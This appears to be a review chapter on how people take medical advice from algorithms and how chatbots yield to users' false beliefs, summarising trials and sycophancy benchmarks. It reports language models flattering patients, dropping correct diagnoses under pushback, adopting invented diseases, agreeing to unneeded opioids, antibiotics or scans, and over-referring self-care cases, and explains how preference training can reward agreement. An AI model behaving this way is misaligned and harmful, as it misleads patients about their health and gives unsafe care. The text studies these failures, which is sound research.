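People might discount a machine's advice even more than a person's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast how well MBA students had done, using details from the students' applications, and offered a bonus for accuracy. Participants chose whether the bonus would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Before choosing, some saw how the model had performed, some saw how they had performed, some saw both and some saw neither.

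Participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate. The same thing happened when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, although the human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across all five studies, the model did better than the human in the results shown to 83% of those who saw both. In the first study, seeing the model's results lowered confidence in it from 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly lower people's confidence in their own forecasts. Most of those who felt equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human.

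Later writers often cited this work as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. On average, participants moved their guesses 45% of the way toward the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, and 30% when it was labelled as coming from other people. The gaps were similar when people predicted the chart positions of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

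The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants chose the model at least as often as a human forecast if they had not yet seen the model make mistakes. People seem to start with a good opinion of algorithms and lose it when they see the algorithms make mistakes. Users of a medical chatbot rarely find out which of its answers were wrong, so this kind of aversion probably explains few of their rejections.

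People can show both algorithm appreciation and egocentric discounting, preferring algorithms to other advisors while still giving their own judgment too much weight. Even at a weight of 0.45, participants relied more on their own estimates than on advice that was almost perfect. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's estimate drew on the guesses of 314 people. The best weight for that estimate was close to 1, but participants gave it 0.34. When people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% preferred an algorithm's estimate to another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

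### Ada and ChatGPT

*Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides a medical test of the view, a randomized trial with 600 people in Germany in March 2024. Each participant read a description of symptoms written by a real patient who was deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, seeing a doctor and self-care. They then saw a result screen from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker that asks about symptoms and suggests possible causes and a level of urgency, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms, so no participant talked with either system.

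The table shows the share of participants who made the right choice.

| Right choice | Before Ada | After Ada | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency care | 63.6% | 81.8% | 68.2% | 90.9% |
| See a doctor | 82.8% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Self-care | 13.1% | 36.9% | 16.3% | 8.1% |
| All cases | 53.2% | 64.5% | 54.8% | 54.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement with Ada came from self-care cases. Judging from the percentages, about 122 people in the Ada group read such a case, and the number who chose correctly rose from 16 to 45. In the ChatGPT group, the number fell from 20 to 10 out of about 123. Correct choices in that group's other two categories rose by eight, so its total barely changed even though its choices shifted toward more urgent care. The changes in emergency cases involved only four or five people in each group and could be due to chance.

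Participants' judgments of self-care cases probably got worse because ChatGPT told too many people to see a doctor. Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies and found that language models recognized 94% of the cases that called for a non-urgent visit to a doctor but only 11% of self-care cases. Laypeople recognized 36% of self-care cases. Someone who rightly planned to stay at home would usually have read that they should see a doctor, and some accepted that advice when they should have rejected it. Of the 50 people who changed their answer after reading ChatGPT's, 39 chose more urgent care.

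The trial's interviews with 24 people who used one of the systems suggest another reason. When an answer listed many possible causes or contradicted what they had believed, some gave up trying to work it out and decided to see a doctor quickly. One had felt sure that a problem wasn't urgent but became confused when ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first.

For Ada, the paper reports that users who began with a wrong answer accepted correct advice in 63 of 170 cases (37%), and that users who began with a right answer resisted wrong advice in 21 of 29 (72%). At face value, these figures support the view, since users rejected nearly two-thirds of Ada's corrections. For ChatGPT, the paper's corresponding figures are 38 of 52 and 22 of 36 (61%). The paper gives the first as 57%, but 38 of 52 is 73%.

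These counts can't all be right. If 53.2% of the 301 Ada users began with the right answer, only about 141 began wrong, fewer than the 170 in the uptake rate. In the ChatGPT group, 50 people changed their answer and the number of right answers fell by about two, so at most 24 people could have moved from wrong to right, not 38. The accuracy figures in the table are consistent with each other, so they are a better guide to what happened. They also suggest that Ada's users could have gained more. Ada gave the right advice in 19 of the 27 cases, so copying it every time would have made about 70% of their answers right, instead of 64.5%.

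### Dermatologists and nurses

Küper and colleagues provide the best evidence that people make too little use of good advice. They asked 223 dermatologists to judge from photographs whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The dermatologists rated each lesion on a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malign"), saw an AI's rating, and could then change their own. The AI was simulated and gave the wrong answer for five lesions. The researchers told participants that it was right about 80% of the time.

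In 1,384 judgments, the dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right. The dermatologist switched to the right answer in only 139 of these (10%). In another 569, the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487 (86%). Overall accuracy rose by one percentage point, from about 64% to 65%. Always following the AI would have raised it to 79%.

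The dermatologists' high resistance to wrong advice was not a sign of good judgment, because someone who accepted 10% of the advice at random would have resisted 90% of the wrong advice, slightly more than they did. They moved their sliders a bit further toward right advice than wrong advice, but the average weight they gave to either was only about 0.1. More experienced dermatologists trusted and relied on the AI less, although they were not measurably more accurate than their colleagues.

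The study's setup probably made uptake look lower than it would be in practice. Küper and colleagues counted any answer between 41 and 60 as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on a malignant lesion, when the AI's answer was 80, counted as not having taken the advice despite moving halfway toward it. The AI also gave only a position on a scale, without reasons. And because the researchers chose its errors at random, it could be wrong about an easy lesion, which might have made a specialist doubt all its other suggestions.

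A study of mostly nurses found much higher acceptance. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed each of 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each one, then learned whether it was correct and gained or lost points.

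Users accepted 568 of 680 correct recommendations (84%) and 374 of 748 wrong ones (50%), so acceptance followed correctness to a fair degree. They made the right choice 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted everything and 52% if they had rejected everything. They also trusted wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. But they accepted more than three wrong recommendations for every correct one they rejected. The count of 112 rejected correct recommendations is also an overestimate, because Choudhury and colleagues counted 50 missing answers as rejections, 26 of them to correct recommendations.

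Participants never gave their own answer first, so we can't calculate uptake or resistance. A nurse who accepted a correct diagnosis may have already reached it while reading the case. The AI was also wrong more than half the time, so participants had many more chances to accept a wrong answer than to reject a correct one.

### When rejecting advice is reasonable

In 1,953 of the judgments, either the dermatologist or the AI was right, but not both, and the AI was right in 71% of these. The dermatologists couldn't know this figure, but they knew that the AI was right about 80% of the time. They should have deferred far more often, unless they thought they could do as well from a photograph alone or feared some errors much more than others.

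The argument that users reject too much good advice was much weaker for laypeople using a language model when these studies took place. In the review by Kopka and colleagues, the models chose the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases and laypeople in 47% to 62%. These ranges overlap, and they come from different studies with different cases. On self-care cases, the models did worse than laypeople. Someone who ignored ChatGPT's advice to see a doctor about a minor complaint was often right to do so. However, the models in the review are old, mostly versions of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and ignoring a more accurate model's advice would do more harm.

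The worked example shows how much depends on the advisor. With the dermatologists' rates, a user who alone gets 50 of 100 questions right and consults a model that gets 80 would score

40 + 40 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.86 = 52.6,

which wastes almost everything the model has to offer. If the user is the one who gets 80 right and the model 50, the same rates give

40 + 10 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.86 = 75.4.

The user now loses fewer than five points by consulting a bad advisor, but the students in Jones and colleagues' first experiment would have lost 25.

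Such caution may come from ordinary life. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, another chapter of the thesis mentioned above, accepts that participants in judge-advisor experiments would earn more by taking more advice. But it argues that they also live in a world where trusting others too much can have very bad consequences. This would make discounting advice a sensible general habit, though not a good response to a particular advisor with a strong record.

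A low uptake rate can also mean that the advice was correct but poor. One person interviewed in the Ada trial had described the symptoms in detail and complained that ChatGPT's answer was still generic, like something from a printed guide. Others wanted to know the likelihood of each diagnosis, which Ada provided and ChatGPT did not. A user who misses a correct recommendation hidden in a list of possibilities, or finds it irrelevant, hasn't really rejected it.

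### Why acceptance varies so much

The next table compares how often people took right and wrong advice. In the first three rows, their initial answer was the opposite of the advice. The Ada figures come from the counts that do not add up, so they are only a rough guide.

| Study | Participants | Form of advice | Took right advice | Took wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | Dermatologists | Position on a slider | 10% | 14% |
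| Kopka and colleagues | Laypeople using Ada | Result screen | 37% | 28% |
| Jones and colleagues | Students, unsure of their answer | Conversation | 76% | 82% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | Mostly nurses | Written recommendation | 84% | 50% |

Some of the gap comes from how the researchers measured reliance. Including cases in which the nurses already agreed with the AI raised their figures, while the rule used to score the dermatologists lowered theirs.

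The form of the advice probably matters more. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations were more than twice as persuasive as bare hints. Yaniv's account of discounting predicts this, because a conversation gives users reasons to compare with their own, while a slider shows only the advisor's conclusion. If form does matter more, the dermatologists' 10% is weak evidence of how people respond to a chatbot that explains itself, as is the students' 76% of how people respond to software that highlights a spot on a scan.

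People also differ in how much they know about the question. The students in the third row were answering the question they felt least sure about, whereas the dermatologists were working in their own specialty. Logg and colleagues found a similar contrast between 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals, who forecast political and business events. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm. Expertise seems to make people less willing to take advice, even when it is better than their own judgment. The view that users reject too much good advice is therefore more convincing for specialists with an accurate tool than for patients with a chatbot.

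The stakes might also affect whether people take advice, but none of these studies put anyone's health at risk. The dermatologists were unpaid, and participants in the Ada trial earned an extra six cents for a right answer. An experiment with real money suggests that a convincing advisor doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They found the chatbot more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisor, but donations did not differ between the three groups. However, a donation is partly a question of values, so people may resist advice about it more than advice about a symptom.

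People may accept a warning about a symptom more readily than reassurance, because a needless visit to the doctor usually does less harm than a missed illness. The changes people made after ChatGPT's advice fit this pattern, but those made after Ada's don't. Forty-eight Ada users moved to less urgent care and 32 to more urgent care, so people will accept reassurance, at least about someone else's symptoms.

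## The view that the model gives way to the user

Some researchers argue that the model's answer often changes to suit the user, whereas those who worry that users accept too much or too little usually treat the answer as fixed and study what the user does with it. If the woman with the sore calf says she has pulled a muscle, a sycophantic chatbot may agree, or it may warn her about a clot and then withdraw the warning when she objects. She stays at home believing she has a second opinion, although the chatbot has only repeated her own. A study that recorded her final choice would count her as accepting the model's advice. Jones and colleagues could hardly have detected this problem, because they told the model which answer to defend.

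A short calculation shows how little such agreement is worth. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model alone picks the right one 80% of the time, whatever the user believes. When its answer differs from the user's, it drops its own in a share *s* of cases. If the user is right, the model ends up agreeing in 0.8 + 0.2*s* of cases. If the user is wrong, it ends up agreeing in 0.2 + 0.8*s*. A user who hears the model agree should therefore multiply the odds of being right by

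(0.8 + 0.2*s*) / (0.2 + 0.8*s*).

If the model never gives way, this factor is 4, so a user who was 50% sure should become 80% sure. If it gives way half the time, the factor is 1.5, and the user should become only 60% sure. If it always gives way, its agreement should not change how sure the user is.

A model that gives way at random disagrees with the user less often, but when it does disagree, the odds that the user is wrong still rise fourfold. If the chatbot still tells the woman to see a doctor after she mentions her muscle, she has as much reason to listen as she would with a model that never gives way.

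### How training can reward agreement

Developers commonly turn a language model into an assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several replies to the same message, and people choose the one they prefer. The developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices, then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher with the preference model. This training need not reward truth directly, so the chatbot learns whatever makes people choose one reply over another.

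A rater who knows little about blood clots might compare two replies to the woman with the sore calf. One tells her that her theory makes sense and explains how to rest a strained muscle. The other contradicts her and tells her to see a doctor that day. The rater may prefer the first reply because they share her belief, or just because it seems friendlier.

Even a slight preference among raters for agreeable replies can have a large effect. In the usual mathematical model, the preference model's scores for two replies differ by the logarithm of the odds that people choose one over the other. If raters choose an agreeable wrong reply over a correct one 55 times out of 100, the difference is ln(55/45) = 0.20. Training to the optimum then multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.20/*β*), where *β* is the strength of a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its original behavior. With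 *β* = 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4-fold, and a chatbot that wrongly agreed in 10% of such cases now does so in 45%. If raters instead chose the correct reply 55 times out of 100, wrongful agreement would fall from 10% to about 1.5%. These numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the optimum, but they show that whether such training produces sycophancy depends on what raters prefer when truth and agreement conflict.

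This explanation comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found that assistants trained on human feedback admitted to mistakes they had not made, gave biased feedback and repeated users' errors. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) reports that the 2023 work also showed that both people and preference models rated replies higher when they affirmed the user. Those assistants are long out of date, but later evidence fits the explanation. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent experiment in which training models to be warmer made them more likely to affirm users' false beliefs.

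### Planted beliefs, pushback and false authority

Researchers can test for medical sycophancy by having the user state a false belief, either in the first message or as an objection to the model's answer. The first method tests whether a stated opinion changes the answer, and the second tests whether the model keeps an answer it has already given. With either method, the user can also claim to be a doctor or cite a study that does not exist. Adding this false authority measures how much weight the model gives to credentials and evidence that it cannot check.

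*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, August 2026) compared all of these. It used 500 medical questions with reference answers from websites of the US National Institutes of Health. A language model wrote a plausible false claim about each question, and a doctor checked the claims. The study then tested the claims on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen2.5-72B from 2024, and GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen3-235B-Thinking from 2025. The table shows how often the models adopted the false claim.

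| What the user added | Claim planted in the first message | Claim made as pushback |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 2.0% | 8.7% |
| One invented source | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| Several invented sources | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Spoke as a layperson | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Claimed to be a physician | 2.9% | 9.0% |

Overall, pushback swayed the models nearly three times as often as a planted claim did (7.0% against 2.5%). The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the pushback figure covers only questions that the model had first answered correctly. Invented sources made planted claims more persuasive but pushback less so. The models' written reasoning suggests that this was because they examined invented evidence more closely when it contradicted an answer they had already given. Models have some reason to give physicians' views more weight, because physicians are more often right, but any user can claim to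 be one.

Even when the researchers put the correct answer into the model's instructions, models gave way to pushback 6.3% of the time. Rates under pushback ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, and they varied even more between questions than between models. A test's overall rate therefore depends heavily on which questions its designers chose.

A patient with a firm theory about his illness usually states it and also describes his symptoms in a way that fits it. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated such patients with 1,273 cases from the US medical licensing exam and tested six models from 2024. Another model played the patient for three rounds, either giving a balanced account or stressing whatever supported a wrong answer. The model under test then chose among four answers.

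| Model | Accuracy, balanced patient | Accuracy, biased patient | Errors that matched the patient's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | not given separately |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% |

The other three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, lost between 19.5 and 25.8 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than guessing. Zuo and colleagues compare the last column with the one-third of errors that would match the patient's belief by chance. That baseline is too low, because they chose the most tempting wrong answer as the patient's belief, and a model would pick that answer more often than the other wrong ones anyway.

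The biased patient also gave a distorted account, which could have misled even a model that wasn't sycophantic. But the conversations still seem to have contained the information needed for the right answer. When o1-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, read GPT-3.5 Turbo's conversations with biased patients, it got 63.7% right. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their patients were unusually stubborn, so the losses may be larger than in ordinary consultations.

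### Wrong diagnoses and invented diseases

If models treated a patient's belief as evidence, they would adopt a nearly correct diagnosis more readily than an absurd one. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues tested this with 1,391 written cases in *The Patient Is Always Right?* (October 2026). The model read the symptoms and ranked the five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then insisted on a belief for three turns without adding any symptoms. The belief could be the correct diagnosis, a close but wrong one, an unrelated disease, a problem with an unrelated organ or a disease that did not exist, such as "Avernex syndrome."

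The researchers tested nine models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B v0.3 from 2024, Gemma-3-27B and its medical version MedGemma-27B from 2025, and Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 from 2026. The last two were OpenAI's and Anthropic's free models at the time. The models took the patient's belief as their leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, averaged over close, unrelated and invented diseases, and in 32.1% for close diagnoses alone. In another 19.5% of conversations, the model moved to a third diagnosis, neither its own first choice nor the patient's.

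| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient named a close wrong one | Adopted the invented disease |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |

The average of 23.2% doesn't represent what most users would see, because it combines small models from 2024 with the free chatbots of 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a close but wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 15.7%. But both models still often abandoned their first diagnosis for some other one.

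Models also changed their diagnosis when the patient expressed mild doubt without naming an alternative. This happened in 65% of conversations on average, more often than with three of the four kinds of patient who had a theory. Weighing evidence does not easily explain these changes, because the patient offered none. A neutral follow-up question had much less effect on most models, even when they had given the diagnosis their highest confidence rating. Perhaps the models treated doubt as a request for a different answer.

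A model does not always lose accuracy by changing its diagnosis. Many of the abandoned diagnoses must have been wrong, because most of the cases came from a hard collection in which OpenAI's o3 names the right diagnosis only about half the time. On the easier exam cases, though, every model lost accuracy when the patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis close to the correct one. The losses ranged from 11.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B to 31.9 for Gemma-3-27B, and the two free chatbots lost about 12 points each.

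Manoranjan and colleagues count every move toward a false belief as sycophancy because the patient adds no symptoms. That is a bit too strict for their most persuasive patient, who claimed to have a rare disease and persuaded the model in 43.0% of conversations. This patient also described years of dismissal by doctors. That history is little evidence of which disease someone has, but it might reasonably make a doctor reconsider an obvious diagnosis.

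### How long a model holds out

Real users may object more than once. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, build up the pressure over five turns, from personal experience and other people's opinions to supposed evidence and direct challenge. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, published in March, used four steps. The user first sounded confused, then repeated a misconception, then told a personal story and finally questioned whether an AI could be trusted. The researchers defined a measure called Resistance:

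Resistance(*t*) = cases in which the model has kept its first answer through pushback *t* ÷ all cases.

The researchers tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on 897 case reports that called for a diagnosis and 1,000 research questions to be answered yes, no or maybe. The table shows Resistance for four of the models.

| Model | Diagnoses, after pushback 1 | Diagnoses, after pushback 4 | Research questions, after pushback 1 | Research questions, after pushback 4 |
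|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 81.3% | 89.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 62.0% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38.6% | 44.8% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 53.4% | 15.5% |

The other six were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku kept only 4.7% of its diagnoses to the end. A full curve is more informative than an average because it shows when a model gives way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up more than half of its diagnoses when the user only sounded confused, while the Gemini models gave up the most diagnoses when the user told a personal story.

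Resistance here counts every change of answer as a failure, even a change from wrong to right, so it differs from users' resistance to wrong advice. A model that never changed its answer would score 100%. Kim and colleagues therefore also compared how often models kept right and wrong first answers to the research questions. GPT-5 kept 11.6% of its right answers through all four pushbacks and 31.6% of its wrong ones. Most of the other models also kept wrong answers more often than right ones, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept right answers more often.

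The answer format may explain some of the difference between how often models gave up correct answers and wrong ones under user pressure. Models tended to choose "maybe", which is easy to defend against any objection, and stay with it. If "maybe" was often the wrong answer, wrong answers would change unusually rarely.

### Patients who demand treatment

A patient can also ask for something the model should refuse. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency visits in which a patient wanted opioids for new back pain, antibiotics for a probably viral sinus infection or a CT scan for an ordinary migraine. In October 2025, they tested 19 models in the role of the doctor, with 75 visits each. The instructions included the relevant medical guideline, and the patient kept pressing for ten exchanges.

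Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed to the unneeded treatment in every visit. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick each agreed in 88% of visits, GPT-3.5 Turbo in 64%, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53% and GLM-4.5-Air in 52%. GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each agreed in 47%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 36%, GPT-5 nano in 31% and GPT-5 in 17%. GPT-4.1 nano, Kimi K2, Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Claude 3.5 Haiku each agreed in less than 10%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 mini never agreed. Two doctors who read 95 of the conversations agreed almost perfectly with the automated judges about whether the model had given in.

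The patient's tactic made little difference, as fear, anecdotes, persistence, confident assertion and supposed studies each succeeded in 35% to 39% of visits. The request mattered more, with models agreeing to 44% of CT scans but 27% of opioid prescriptions. All of GPT-5's failures involved scans. Peng and colleagues suggest that models resist better when the harm is vivid and immediate, as with opioids, than when it is diffuse, as with an unnecessary scan.

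Four models appear both in this test and in the one by Kim and colleagues, and they do not rank in the same order.

| Model | Kept its diagnosis through four pushbacks | Did not agree to unneeded treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 100% |

The model that most often gave up its diagnosis never gave in to a demand for treatment. This is evidence against treating sycophancy as a single trait that models have to different degrees. An open diagnosis leaves more room for doubt than a treatment decision covered by a guideline in the model's instructions. One test is not enough to call any of these models safe for patients.

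In *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave models illogical requests about drugs. Peng and colleagues report that even the most advanced models in that study initially complied in up to 100% of cases. A model that can spot the mistake may still comply, so high scores on medical exams do not rule out this failure.

### Relatives who play symptoms down

Soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the test that Advisory Board described, and reported it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). When family or friends minimized the symptoms, the recommendations in edge cases shifted significantly, mostly toward less urgent care.

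The phrase "almost 12 times more likely" overstates the effect and its certainty. The reported figure is an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6. If advice shifted in 20% of edge cases without the remark, that ratio would mean it shifted in about 75% with the remark, which is less than four times as often. The ratio also counts shifts in both directions.

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, object that the study used an exam format, in which the chatbot had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions or draw freely on its knowledge. This is a serious objection to the finding that the chatbot underrated 52% of emergencies. It is a weaker objection to the effect of the relatives' remarks, because the researchers used the same format with and without them. The format may still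 have enlarged that effect, since a chatbot that could ask about the symptoms could have relied on more than a relative's opinion.

### Models also follow other sources

In that study, the chatbot moved toward the view of someone other than the user. Shapira and colleagues argue that this is the normal pattern. They say models revise their answers in response to whatever information a conversation contains, a process they call in-context updating. They treat sycophancy about facts as a case of this process in which the model gives the user's claim too much weight.

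The researchers tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, all from 2026, on multiple-choice questions about many subjects. Each question came with a claim in favor of a wrong answer, and they varied who made the claim. Models followed a credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt said it was more accurate. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's answer.

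Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree in order to please. They told a model either that the user would see its answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answer by about the same amount in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models work out, in each conversation, how to win the user's approval. It is weaker evidence against the training explanation, because if training rewards agreement for long enough, the habit may persist even when nobody is there to approve. But models followed unsupported claims more often when they came from the user than from a neutral third party, which suggests that the user gets some special treatment.

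To find out whether sycophancy and useful updating share a mechanism, the researchers examined the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, in two older open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, they identified 1,000 of the billions of weights as supporting sycophancy and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell, and performance on general tasks barely changed, but the models also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. About a third of the 1,000 weights also turned up in a separate search for weights that support learning from reliable sources.

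A patient hears her own belief repeated whether the chatbot agrees out of habit or because it overrates her opinion, so the difference matters little to her. The findings matter more to anyone trying to reduce sycophancy, because a model may become less sycophantic simply by becoming harder to correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from credible sources, compared with 98%. Half of all these suggestions were correct.

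The 78% is also surprising because Sonnet 5 was the steadiest model in the test by Manoranjan and colleagues. The two tests differ in subject and format, and the patients in Manoranjan's test argued for false beliefs. The contrast between the results is another reason to doubt that one number can describe how sycophantic a model is.

### Engaging with a view without yielding to it

A chatbot can take the woman's theory seriously and still tell her to see a doctor. It might say that a strain is quite possible after a hard run, but that a clot can feel the same, so someone needs to check. Psychologists call this conversational receptiveness, which means using language that shows the speaker is willing to engage with an opposing view. Isley and colleagues argue that tests of social sycophancy often penalize it by mistake.

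In one study, researchers took Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, and had a model rewrite other users' critical replies to be more receptive. The rewritten replies kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet they scored higher on standard measures of social sycophancy. These measures are based on validation, positive language and indirectness, which are also common ways to disagree politely. Participants in a further experiment expected people to be more likely to listen to the receptive versions. The study was about moral advice, but a medical warning is also unlikely to help a patient who stops reading it.

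Telling a model to be more receptive can still make it defer to the user. Isley and colleagues compared a model's verdict on a story told by the user with its verdict on the same story told in the third person. On their scale, 0.5 means the user's perspective makes no difference, and higher scores mean the model favors the user. Telling the models to be more receptive raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first reached a verdict and then revised the wording, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies still became much more receptive.

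Kim and colleagues noticed a similar distinction in medical conversations. Both models that kept their answers and models that dropped them used phrases such as "You raise a valid point". The Gemini models tended to follow the phrase with "but" and defend their answer, while the Claude models tended to go along with the objection. These observations come from reading the replies, so they don't show that teaching a model to say "but" would make it keep its answer.

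*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) includes the distinction in a five-point scale. A model that immediately drops its reasoning gets 1, and one that keeps its position without explaining why the user is wrong gets 3. To get the top score, a model must respectfully explain its clinical reasons for disagreeing, without giving in or becoming rigid. The descriptions are all written for cases where the user is wrong, so the scale doesn't specify how to score a model that rightly changes its mind.

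### When the model should change its answer

If the model had repeated its warning after the woman reported a clear scan, it would have ignored new evidence. Any test made up only of false objections would reward that failure. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) deals with part of this problem by removing prompts that contain new evidence, so that only the user's attitude can change the model's expressed belief. The score is the slope of the model's expressed belief against the user's, measured in log-odds and multiplied by 100. A score of 28 means that if the user goes from 50% to 90% sure of a claim, the model's expressed belief goes from 50% to about 65%.

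In August 2026, leading models' scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. When the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted, Fable 5 scored 19 and other leading models scored as high as 70. A patient who asks for a recovery plan for her muscle strain may therefore meet less disagreement than one who asks whether she has a strain. The questions covered seven fields, though, and the results for medicine alone might differ. The score also measures only how far a model's answers shift without evidence, so a model that ignored everything, including scan results, would get a perfect score of 0.

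In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured conviction, or how well a model keeps a right answer while the user suggests one wrong alternative after another. They tested GPT-4o from August 2024, GPT-5.2 as of January 2026, and 15 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, released in 2024 and 2025. On exam questions, the 17 models averaged 57.4% when they saw all the options at once, but 41.0% when the wrong options arrived one by one. GPT-5.2's score barely changed, from 90.5% to 89.8%.

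Flexibility means switching to a right answer when it appears. The model was first given one wrong option and correctly answered "none of the above." The user then suggested either the right answer or another wrong one. The table shows how often four models switched, on exam questions and on harder cases from medical journals.

| Model | Exam, right suggestion | Exam, wrong suggestion | Journal cases, right suggestion | Journal cases, wrong suggestion |
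|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 4% | 93% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 15% | 94% | 53% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 92% | 39% | 93% | 60% |
| Qwen 3 (32B) | 48% | 49% | 47% | 47% |

The measures are again uptake of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice, but now the model receives the advice. On the exam questions, GPT-5.2 had an uptake of 93% and a resistance of 96%, so it was very good at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. For Qwen 3 (32B), the two add up to 99%, which means it accepted right and wrong suggestions about equally often. Guo and colleagues call this pattern blind switching. On the journal cases, GPT-4o accepted slightly more of the right suggestions than GPT-5.2 did, but it also accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

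The 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3 all switched answers about half the time on the exam questions, whether the suggestion was right or wrong, although the larger versions had more medical knowledge. This isn't necessarily deference, because the models may have handled the test's stick-or-switch instruction badly.

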